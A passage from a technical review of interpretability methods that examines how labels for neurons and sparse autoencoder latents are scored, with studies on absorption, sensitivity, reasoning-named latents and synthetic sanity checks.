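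Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in one input in 10,000 and a unit fires on exactly those inputs. A label that covers twice as many inputs, including all the correct ones, wrongly predicts activation on one more input in 10,000. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and unit agree, drops from 1 to 0.9999, which is too small a change to count. Precision drops from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67. Training pushes the latents of a sparse autoencoder to be inactive nearly all the time, so a score that fails when activations are rare is even less suitable for latents than for neurons.

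Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as necessary but not sufficient, so they ran a second comparison on units whose function is already known, such as the output neurons of a classifier, each of which stands for one category. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label with each metric, then measured how reliably the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. F1 and IoU got 0.81, probably because they lose information by reducing each activation to "on" or "off". Correlation with top and random inputs got 0.66. Cosine similarity is also very sensitive to a unit's average activation, a drawback these figures don't show.

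A rank-based version of the top-and-random correlation scored only 0.34. Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024) used this version to grade their labels in two influential studies of latents. High scores from this method are therefore weak evidence that the labels are right, though the labels may still be correct.

The output neurons of a classifier are also an easy case, because each one is trained to match a concept with a definite name. A score that works well on them might do worse on a hidden unit that nobody designed to represent anything.

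### Newer labels for latents

When researchers moved from neurons to latents, they largely kept grading labels by simulator correlation. In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that use this method, most of them published after the audit by Huang and colleagues. They also object that the simulator is itself a language model that nobody fully understands. A high score might reflect a good label or the simulator's ability to predict which words in a text are likely to matter.

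Paulo and colleagues (2024) replaced the graded prediction with classification tasks, which Feldhus and Kopf list as "detection" and "fuzzing". Classification is easier for a judge than guessing a number for each token, but the result still depends on which texts the judge sees. If they are all either top activations or random text, a label that is too broad can still pass. Texts that activate the latent weakly or moderately would expose a label that fits only the strongest activations, so a score is much more informative if it is reported separately for each level of activation.

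Most labels that people look up are on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts latents from many models with automatically written labels. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues graded a sample of these labels for latents of Llama-3.1-8B and found an average simulator correlation of 0.43. They then fine-tuned the same model on Neuronpedia's labels to produce a label directly from a latent's direction. The trained model's labels for unseen latents scored 0.45, slightly higher than the labels written for those latents in the usual way. A model can outperform the labels it was trained on if their errors are partly random, because training averages some of them out.

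Other recent systems test their labels against the network and revise them. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes four explanations for a latent based on the ten texts that activate it most strongly. GPT-5 then writes a new text that should activate the latent if an explanation is true, and the system measures the latent's activation on that text. Depending on the result, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the explanation, or tries another test.

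One latent in the model Qwen3-4B shows why this helps. Neuronpedia labeled it "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The new system tried "won't" and "don't" and got no activation, because the latent responds to "can't" and little else. The top texts repeatedly contain "can't", so a model that reads only those texts naturally describes the general category. It has to look at other examples to discover that the category is too broad.

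Han and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on ten latents from each of twelve layers, four in each of three models. Averaged over the layers, "generative accuracy", which measures how reliably texts written from a label activate the latent, rose from 0.30 to 0.59. "Predictive accuracy", which measures how well a label predicts activations on unseen text, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. GPT-5 wrote both kinds of label, so the difference comes from the testing. Ten latents per layer is a small sample, though, and the results for single layers vary a lot.

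The new labels are much better at naming something that will activate a latent, but only a little better at predicting when it fires. Generative accuracy uses only texts that fit the label, so it is a form of precision. It penalises a label that is too broad, like the one about contractions, but not one that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests with generated inputs have this bias, since the generated texts never cover everything that belongs to a concept.

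In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the network's activations to train a labeller. The labeller first learned to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposed several labels for each new latent, and another model wrote texts to fit each one. The label whose texts produced the highest activation became the preferred answer for further training. They repeated this once with the improved model. They compared the resulting labels with Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, and with labels that stronger models wrote for the same site. The table gives generative accuracy in per cent.

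| Model and layer tested | Default label | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, first | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, second | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, first | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, second | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

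For the two smaller models, most of the improvement over the default labels comes from using a better language model to write them. Training on activations adds another 3 to 6 points over the best of those labels. For Gemma-2-27B, training on activations contributes more than using a better language model, and in one layer GPT-5's labels are slightly worse than the defaults.

Because the training rewards the single highest activation that any text produces, it favours labels that name the strongest trigger, whatever else the latent responds to. For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, the default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written to fit it produced no activation. The new label names the programming language Dart, its core library, a particular file and several terms used in Dart code. A text combining these produced an activation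 of 135.5, while the highest value in Neuronpedia's records was 80.6. The new label is clearly better than the old one, but we can't infer how the latent responds to ordinary code from a text more extreme than anything on record, for much the same reason that we couldn't infer how 3b:379 responds to photographs from drawn curves.

He et al. have some evidence that their labels are usefully more specific. They looked for latents with very different directions but similar labels, such as two that Neuronpedia described as "technical terms related to web development and design" and "technical terms related to databases and software development". Their measure of such collisions was 15.9 per cent with the default labels, 6.7 per cent with labels by Claude and 3.7 per cent with their own.

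*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also generates labels from a latent's direction alone, without showing the labeller any text that activates the latent. A judge then decided whether each label agreed with Neuronpedia's. Agreement ranged from 3.9 per cent, in a late layer of a model with one billion parameters, to 80.5 per cent, in an early layer of one with 27 billion. Meng and colleagues call this agreement, not correctness, because the reference labels are themselves guesses based on top texts. They tested only latents whose top texts share a coherent pattern and whose reference label fits it. This makes the comparison fairer to the labeller, but it removes the latents that are hardest to describe, so even the best result doesn't apply to the dictionary as a whole.

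### A poor label or an untidy unit

A low score can mean that a unit with one clear function has a bad label, which a better labeller would fix. It can also mean that the unit does several unrelated things and no short label would fit, which is a fact about the network or the autoencoder rather than the labeller.

The scores alone can't distinguish a polysemantic unit from a unit that fires on one broad concept. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a polysemantic unit as one that fires on concept A or concept B. A label that mentions only A is then too narrow, and it gets the same low recall as the label "dog" for a unit that fires on all pets. The two units differ in whether a short phrase can cover everything they fire on.

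When Huang and colleagues looked at individual errors, they found some that a better label could fix and others that it probably would not. One neuron was labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When they replaced words like "negligible" and "trivial" with opposites like "drastic" and "momentous", the neuron fired about as strongly. The label was therefore too narrow, and one such as "how large or important a change is" would cover both sets of words. They found at least 6 neurons of this kind among 100 with false alarms. Most of the others seemed to have an unrelated second function, which a better phrase would probably not have captured.

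For latents, the best evidence that labels are often to blame for low scores is that changing only the labels changes the scores so much. When Claude replaced GPT-4o-mini as the labeller for one layer of Gemma-2-9B, generative accuracy nearly doubled with the same latents. GPT-4o-mini's labelling therefore accounts for a good part of the default labels' low scores.

Li and colleagues come closest to counting the causes of disagreement between labels. They examined by hand 100 cases in which a judge model had given their trained labeller the lowest possible score for disagreeing with Neuronpedia.

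| Cause of the disagreement | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's label was vague or wrong | 43.5% |
| The trained labeller was wrong | about 27% |
| The latent fires too rarely to give enough examples | 18% |
| The judge misjudged two similar labels | 11% |

In one of these cases, a latent fires on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labels it "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes", while the trained labeller described it as phrases that compare or contrast ideas. The judge counted the labeller's description as a complete failure, as would anyone who took Neuronpedia's label as the truth.

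The latents in the 18 per cent fire on fewer than one token in 100,000, and a handful of examples can fit many descriptions equally well. This lack of examples seems to be another cause of mismatches, separate from careless labels and untidy latents. Such a latent may have a clear function that nobody can yet confirm.

The table covers only failures, so it over-represents whatever makes a labeller and Neuronpedia disagree. Its figures are therefore not estimates for latents in general. It also has no category for latents with several functions. If a latent fires on A and B, and one label is A while the other is B, a reader has to call one of them wrong or vague. Some of the 43.5 per cent might be such cases. The analysis shows that poor reference labels are common enough to distort the scores, but not how many latents could be given a good short label.

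Han and colleagues allow a latent to have more than one label, which is a more direct way to look for units that don't fit a single concept. If their system accepts two explanations that don't overlap, it reports both. For example, it reports that a latent in GPT-OSS-20B activates strongly on the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it, and weakly on "aquatic" when that appears in the same list of habitats. This could be described as either one function with some weaker related activations or two functions. Each added clause makes the description fit better without making the latent any simpler. In the extreme case, the label just lists everything the latent has ever fired on. A good score therefore supports a name like "terrestrial detector" only if the scored label was about as short as the name.

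## Inputs designed to break a label

In ordinary text, a concept usually appears alongside other features that a unit could respond to instead. People who work through a problem in writing tend to use phrases like "wait" and "I need to", so a unit that responds only to these phrases will look like a reasoning detector on almost any natural sample. Testing the label on more natural text won't reveal the mistake, but researchers can expose it by writing text that contains reasoning without these phrases, or the phrases without reasoning.

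### One neuron in three datasets

An early warning came from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), who changed only the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, they studied BERT, a 2018 language model that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that activated it most.

Neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs when tested on questions from the website Quora. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Any of these patterns would have made a convincing label for someone with only one dataset.

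Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

The researchers also tried random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of neurons, and annotators found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets of top sentences for these directions. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore not evidence that the neuron has a special role in the network. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be near each other and share a topic. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the furthest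 sentences differ between datasets.

Some neurons did track something more general. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from each fifth to the next. For 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, it did so in all four datasets. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 1.7 per cent of pairs in a single dataset, and almost never in all four. So BERT does have directions with a stable meaning, but looking at the ten sentences with the highest activation is a poor way to find them.

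### Latents named after reasoning

Several groups have searched for "reasoning features" by comparing how strongly latents fire on written-out reasoning and on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected latents in the same way and then tried to refute the label. They required a genuine reasoning latent to fire much more on text with reasoning than on text without it, not to fire on text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, and to keep firing when the reasoning is reworded.

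To find candidates, they took 1,000 texts from a reasoning dataset and 1,000 from a general collection, each 64 tokens long, and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text. They then calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of the pooled standard deviation $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The 100 latents with the largest $d$ became the candidates. In the main experiments, their average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, a medium to large difference.

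The study has 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combine two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, with seven layers from three models. Six more use both datasets with three other models, and the last two rank the latents in other ways. For the same layer of a Gemma 3 model, only 11 to 32 of the 100 candidates chosen with mathematics problems were also chosen with general questions. As with neuron 221, a latent's name depends partly on the text the researcher used.

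Ma and colleagues first tried to refute the label by token injection. For each candidate, they identified the tokens on which it fired most strongly and inserted a few of them, for example three single tokens or two pairs, into text that contained no reasoning. They tried eight methods, such as putting the tokens at the start or scattering them through the text, and kept the one with the largest effect.

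In the main configurations, injection increased the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of candidates. An increase counts if $d$ is at least 0.2, a small effect. The table shows large effects separately, and the ranges cover the layers and datasets tested with each model.

| Model | Candidates with any effect | Candidates with a large effect ($d \geq 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
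| Gemma-3-12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

A few words are enough to activate many latents in Gemma-3-4B strongly. This is rare in the Gemma 2 models, and a small effect shows only that the words contribute to the activation. In the configuration where injection affected the fewest Gemma 3 candidates, the median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after injection and 144 on reasoning, so injection closed only about a third of the gap. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which suggest that injection closed nearly the whole gap and so overstate its effect on a typical latent.

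The researchers then used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples to 248 of the unaffected candidates, up to 20 from each main configuration. For each latent, Gemini received texts that activated it and generated a hypothesis about what it detects. Gemini then wrote texts without reasoning that fit the hypothesis, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. A text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it activated the latent above half of its highest value on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation was below a twentieth of that value. The search stopped after three false alarms and three misses, or after ten rounds. Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning latents, nor any of the 126 it examined in the other configurations.

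One latent in Gemma-3-4B fires on a passage in which the writer needs to work out how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. It doesn't fire on a paraphrase of the same subtraction without "I" or "need", but it fires on a story about someone who "comprehensively" stocked a break room with coffee and "thoroughly" organised some cables. This is good evidence that the latent responds to a style of writing rather than to arithmetic.

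Other counterexamples are less convincing. In one "non-reasoning" text, a person assembling a bookshelf has to determine which board goes at the bottom and looks for the pre-drilled holes, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases also remove the concept along with the wording. A passage in which the writer plans how to approach the ethics of AI became a plain statement about where the risks are greatest, and a latent that detects planning should not activate on it. Gemini also both wrote the tests and judged the results, and almost any unit might fail a determined search for three false alarms and three misses. A useful comparison would be how many latents with modest labels, such as a single word, fail the same search.

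Even with these reservations, "reasoning" is too strong a label for the latents tested, though they may still carry some information about reasoning. In the two runs with other rankings, the selected latents fired more strongly on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary one about 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ma and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a latent might respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over many latents. They measured activations while each model read a given text, so their tests concern reasoning in the text, which may not coincide with reasoning by the model.

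### Why sparsity may favour cues

Ma and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect such latents. They describe an activation during reasoning as the sum of a fixed cue and a part that varies:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ stands for everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to another, spread evenly over many other directions. In the best case, the autoencoder has a latent for each of these directions. Even then, its loss includes a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on activity. The solution that minimizes the loss lowers each latent's value by $\lambda/2$ and sets any value smaller than that to zero. This reduction applies once to the cue but separately to each small component of $g$.

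With invented values of $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cutoff is 0.2. The table gives the expected share of each part's squared length that remains after the penalty.

| Directions sharing the varying part | Typical size in each direction | Varying part left | Cue left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 64% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1% | 64% |

The argument assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the penalty would also apply to it only once, and it would survive as well as the cue does. So the theory shows how a latent could come to track "wait" instead of reasoning, but not that this happened in Gemma. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

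If they are right, the problem should affect any behaviour that takes many forms but often comes with a few stock phrases. They mention a related case in which latents that predict whether a model will refuse a request also correlate with particular refusal phrases.

A latent labelled "deception" needs the same kind of test, especially if someone wants to use it to check whether a model is lying. One set of texts should be deceptive without mentioning deception, such as a sales pitch that praises a car's new paint and leaves out a past crash. Another should use words associated with deception but be honest, such as a dictionary entry for "fraud". A latent that fires only on the second set detects the topic rather than the behaviour. It might still be useful for finding documents about fraud, but if it didn't fire on the sales pitch, that would be no evidence that the seller is honest.

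### How often a latent survives rewording

Gemini was searching for paraphrases that stop a latent from firing, so the ones it found don't show how often a latent misses ordinary rewrites. Sensitivity measures this by taking texts similar to a latent's own examples and counting the share on which the latent fires. It is close to precision when a label is used to predict when a unit fires, except that the test texts can be based directly on the examples, without a label.

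Turner, Jermyn and Batson measured sensitivity in 2024 by searching existing text for passages that fit a description of the latent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu used no description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate a latent, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the latent. In early trials they also gave it an automatically written label, but the resulting texts activated the latent less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

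This test uses no label, so a labelling error can't explain a low score. But a score could still be low because the texts GPT-4.1-mini wrote were not similar enough to the original snippets. To check this, human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with the snippets they were based on, without knowing which texts had failed. They rated 79 per cent of these texts "indistinguishable" from the snippets, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate the latent. Most of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than the texts.

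In an autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents that Tian and colleagues tested scored at least 0.9 for how well a label predicts when they fire. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth. Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable latents with poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6 per cent of the latents with good labels. However, the sample favours latents that fire on the new texts, because the researchers excluded latents that fire rarely and those that stopped firing when their own examples were shortened, which left 2,061 of 10,000.

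Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. A known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a "mathematics" latent might not fire on algebra because algebra has its own latent.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, who are not the team that audited GPT-4's labels, used paraphrases instead of similar texts. GPT-4o reworded each text, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. The sensitivity of latent $i$ is then the probability that it fires on a paraphrase $x'$, given that it fires on the original $x$:

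$$S_i = P(i \text{ fires on } x' \mid i \text{ fires on } x)$$

They studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each input. In GPT-2, they looked at "rare" latents, which fire on 0.5 to 5 per cent of inputs. The sensitivity of these latents fell from 0.645 with $k = 32$ to 0.497 with $k = 128$, although the larger $k$ made the reconstructed activations more accurate. Making the dictionary four times as large hardly changed the latents' sensitivity.

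The reason seems to be that a larger $k$ lowers the cutoff to where scores lie close together, so a small change can reorder the latents there. With $k = 128$, the researchers divided active latents into eight groups by their distance above the cutoff. After a paraphrase, 94 per cent of the nearest group dropped out, and the group's average rank went from 120 to 156. In the furthest group, 0.6 per cent dropped out. So a latent can stop firing because others have narrowly overtaken it, even if its own score has barely changed.

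These results are hard to reconcile with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity falls as the dictionary grows and rises when more latents are active at once. The two teams used different kinds of test text and mostly different autoencoders. Huang and colleagues also averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in a text before applying the autoencoder, whereas researchers normally read latents token by token. Until someone applies both measures to the same autoencoders, it is hard to know which of these differences explains the disagreement.

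Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a training penalty for latents that are active on the original text but rank too low on its paraphrase. On new texts, the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of accuracy. It rose slightly in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.929 to 0.946, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. Part of the gain in GPT-2 could come from latents firing more readily in general, since active latents also became more likely to stay active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text. The difference between related and unrelated paraphrases grew only from 0.238 to 0.248.

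Huang and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity is not always a fault, because some latents properly track wording. The latent in Qwen3-4B that responds to "can't" should stop firing when a paraphrase uses "is unable to". That behavior supports the label "the word *can't*", but it would count as an error if the label were "inability".

### Neurons that respond to what is missing

Similar texts and paraphrases are based on inputs that activate a unit, so they can't identify a concept that matters because it is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. This can happen when a neuron has a positive weight from a detector for one dog breed and a negative weight from a detector for another. The images that activate it most will show the first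 breed and give no sign of the second.

A small network was trained to sort images by whether they contain a green pixel. Its output for "no green pixel" is highest on images with red and blue pixels, so a person who labels the output from those images would never mention green. The green pixel appears only in the images that give the output its lowest values.

Hesse and colleagues tested larger image classifiers by pasting a small patch into one corner of the 100 images that most activate each unit in the final layer before classification. The table shows the average activation.

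| Classifier | No patch | Random patch | Patch from images with the lowest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the chosen patches remove most of the activation, while random patches remove little. The effect is much smaller in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Even a random patch lowers the average activation, so almost any neuron would meet the literal definition, and the size of the drop matters more than whether there is one.

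In ResNet-50, one channel that matters for recognising Border Collies is suppressed by patches showing Leonbergers, another breed. The label "Border Collie detector" would describe only half of the channel's behaviour. The curve detector 3b:379 also fits the definition, since curves facing the wrong way lower its value. Methods that label a unit from its top examples would miss this suppression. A simple remedy is to also examine the inputs that give the unit its lowest values, measured before the network replaces negative values with zero. Hesse and colleagues tested only image classifiers and leave language models to future work.

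Overlooking a model's use of absent features can have practical consequences. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, and no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. A standard correction taught the model not to treat the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When the patches appeared beside malignant lesions instead, the model recognised only 17 per cent of those lesions. Also correcting its use of the missing patch raised this to 43 per cent. On pictures without the bias, average accuracy rose from 77 to 81 per cent, the same as for a model trained on unbiased data.

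## Tests against known features and random baselines

When a unit is tested with paraphrases and counterexamples, people can disagree about what it should have done. Testing whether a unit detects words that start with S avoids this problem, because the correct answer for a word like "short" is clear. Researchers can control the test further by building artificial activations from known features and checking whether an autoencoder finds them, or by measuring how well a partly random autoencoder scores on the usual tests.

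### The latent that skips "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how well latents identify first letters, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for that model. For each letter, they trained a probe on the model's activations, then picked the latent whose direction was closest to the probe's. No autoencoder's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

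One latent in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires instead. Its component along the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth as large as the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

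The team tested whether the model uses this component by ablating latents at the word "short" and measuring how much the model's preference for S over other letters changed. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the S component from its direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model represents the fact that "short" starts with S, but someone who watched only the "starts with S" latent would conclude that it doesn't.

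This is feature absorption, and the team measured how often it happens:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

They first identified the latent or latents that detect a letter, then collected the tokens that the probe gets right but on which none of these latents fire. A token counts as absorbed if one other latent has an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than the next largest. That latent's direction must also have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

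Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens starting with S, the S latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of the misses pass both tests. The absorption rate is then 6 per cent, and the other 90 misses remain unexplained. The team considers the rate an underestimate because it leaves out tokens where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. The team chose the cutoffs by inspecting the data by hand. The method also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to a different token.

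Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider autoencoders and those with fewer active latents had more absorption.

### Why sparsity rewards the gap

A small example, based on a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, shows why training produces these gaps. Suppose that a parent feature, such as "starts with S", is present in 25 per cent of inputs, and a child feature, such as "short", is present in 5 per cent and never appears without the parent. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular.

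Without absorption, each feature has its own latent, and an input with both features activates both. When the child latent absorbs the parent feature, its direction becomes the sum of the two features' directions, so it can reconstruct the input by itself and the parent latent stays off.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
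| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The rebuilt activations are perfect in both cases, so absorption costs no accuracy and saves a sixth of the active latents. The parent latent now fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain its feature. If the label predicts the unit, its precision drops from 1 to 0.80. (Chanin and colleagues use the opposite convention and call this a loss of recall.)

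Training can also drift into absorption gradually. Let $\delta$ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, with the parent latent firing at strength $1-\delta$ when both features are present. The average total strength, which the standard design penalises, is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

Every increase in $\delta$ lowers the penalty. This calculation allows the child latent's direction to be longer than 1. Many designs fix the length at 1, so the child latent would have to fire at $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The average with full absorption would then be 0.27, still below 0.30.

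Autoencoders trained on the toy data learned this solution. When the researchers varied the parent's strength, absorption became partial. The parent latent fired at 1.00 on an input with the parent alone and at 0.22 when the child was also present. It turned off completely when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When 5 per cent of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent fell only to 0.67. A test that counts any activation above zero as firing would miss most of these partial drops.

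This argument applies beyond spelling to any general concept with common special cases, such as "weekday", which includes "Wednesday". A latent with a broad name is therefore more likely to miss some cases of its concept than one named after a single word.

### Splitting and an attempted repair

Absorption is related to a milder effect called splitting, where one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They detected splitting by adding latents to a probe one at a time and checking whether F1 rose by more than 0.03.

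Splitting does little harm if the parts are easy to recognise and together cover the concept. If one latent covers capital letters and another covers lowercase, a researcher can use both or report that the dictionary distinguishes them. With absorption, the cases a latent misses are hard to guess from its name, and they may be spread over many latents named after single words.

To reduce absorption, *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives each specific latent a more general parent. The specific latent can fire only when its parent does, so it can't simply take the parent's place. The paper reports absorption equal to or lower than that of other designs.

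But firing together doesn't guarantee a shared meaning. In one of their autoencoders, a latent that mainly responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", also fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". A latent for political parties therefore passes the usual test for being its child. Another latent fires on about 20 per cent of tokens with no recognisable pattern, so it would qualify as the parent of almost any latent. Cao and colleagues add a second condition, that the parent's and the child's directions must both point towards the child concept. This rules out the false parent-child match, but the time latent still fires on party names, so a rule that prevents misses can leave false alarms in place.

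### Latents wider than their labels

First letters also make it possible to count false alarms. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs it covers and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. The mismatch between concept $C$ and latent set $\theta$ is the share of inputs that belong to exactly one of them:

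$$\text{error} = \mu\big((C \setminus \theta) \cup (\theta \setminus C)\big)$$

The first part contains the misses and the second contains the false alarms.

One test compared 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with the first letters of 168,964 tokens. For each letter, it used the latent that fired on the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70 per cent of those starting with the letter. Only 5 per cent of these latents roughly matched their letter, and most fired more broadly. The latent for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", and latents for other letters often fire on tokens where the letter comes second. "The letter near the start" would describe many of them better, though still not exactly. A written rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

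The 70 per cent requirement partly explains why the chosen latents fire so broadly. A latent that fired on 60 per cent of the "b" tokens and nothing else would not have qualified, although many people would call it a "b" detector. The 5 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of letters for which a dictionary has any useful latent.

Zhang and colleagues use the same analysis to argue for a different view of absorption, in which it can be an overlap between two concepts the model has learned, neither of which is the human one. In one dictionary, the latent for "s" misses 682 tokens that start with the letter, and 306 of these activate a latent for the fragment "st". But the "st" latent also fires on "estanding", which doesn't start with "s". Across the dictionary, nearly all the latents that absorb a letter fire on sets of tokens that only partly overlap with the letter latent's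 set, and about half of their tokens start with a different letter.

On the first account, the autoencoder has damaged a clean "starts with S" latent, while on the second there may never have been one. Either way, a person who relies on the latent's name will miss "short". Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with days of the week, which have their own latents, often largely outside the "time" latent's set.

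A single latent may be unable to match some concepts. In the standard design, a latent fires when a weighted sum of activations exceeds a threshold, so it fires for everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. One such boundary can't isolate a concept that has other concepts on every side. In a two-dimensional test with such a concept, the best single latent had an F1 of 0.405, while requiring seven latents to fire together raised it to 0.887. For photographs of tench, a type of fish, using five latents instead of one raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768.

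This limit is weaker for TopK autoencoders. They keep only the k largest latents active on each input, so each latent's boundary depends on the other latents and can be more complicated. For 12 of 15 concepts in images and reviews, the best match was a single TopK latent. A poor match in a standard autoencoder can therefore come from the shape of the sets of inputs that activate its latents, even if the network represents the concept well.

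### Planting the answer

Researchers can choose the features themselves when they use artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features. They made each artificial activation by adding together about 20 of these features at varying strengths. They then trained four designs of autoencoder on this data, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the number of features in the data and roughly how many were active at once.

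The usual measure of success is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt version captures. When all planted features were equally common, three designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In BatchTopK, one of the three, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

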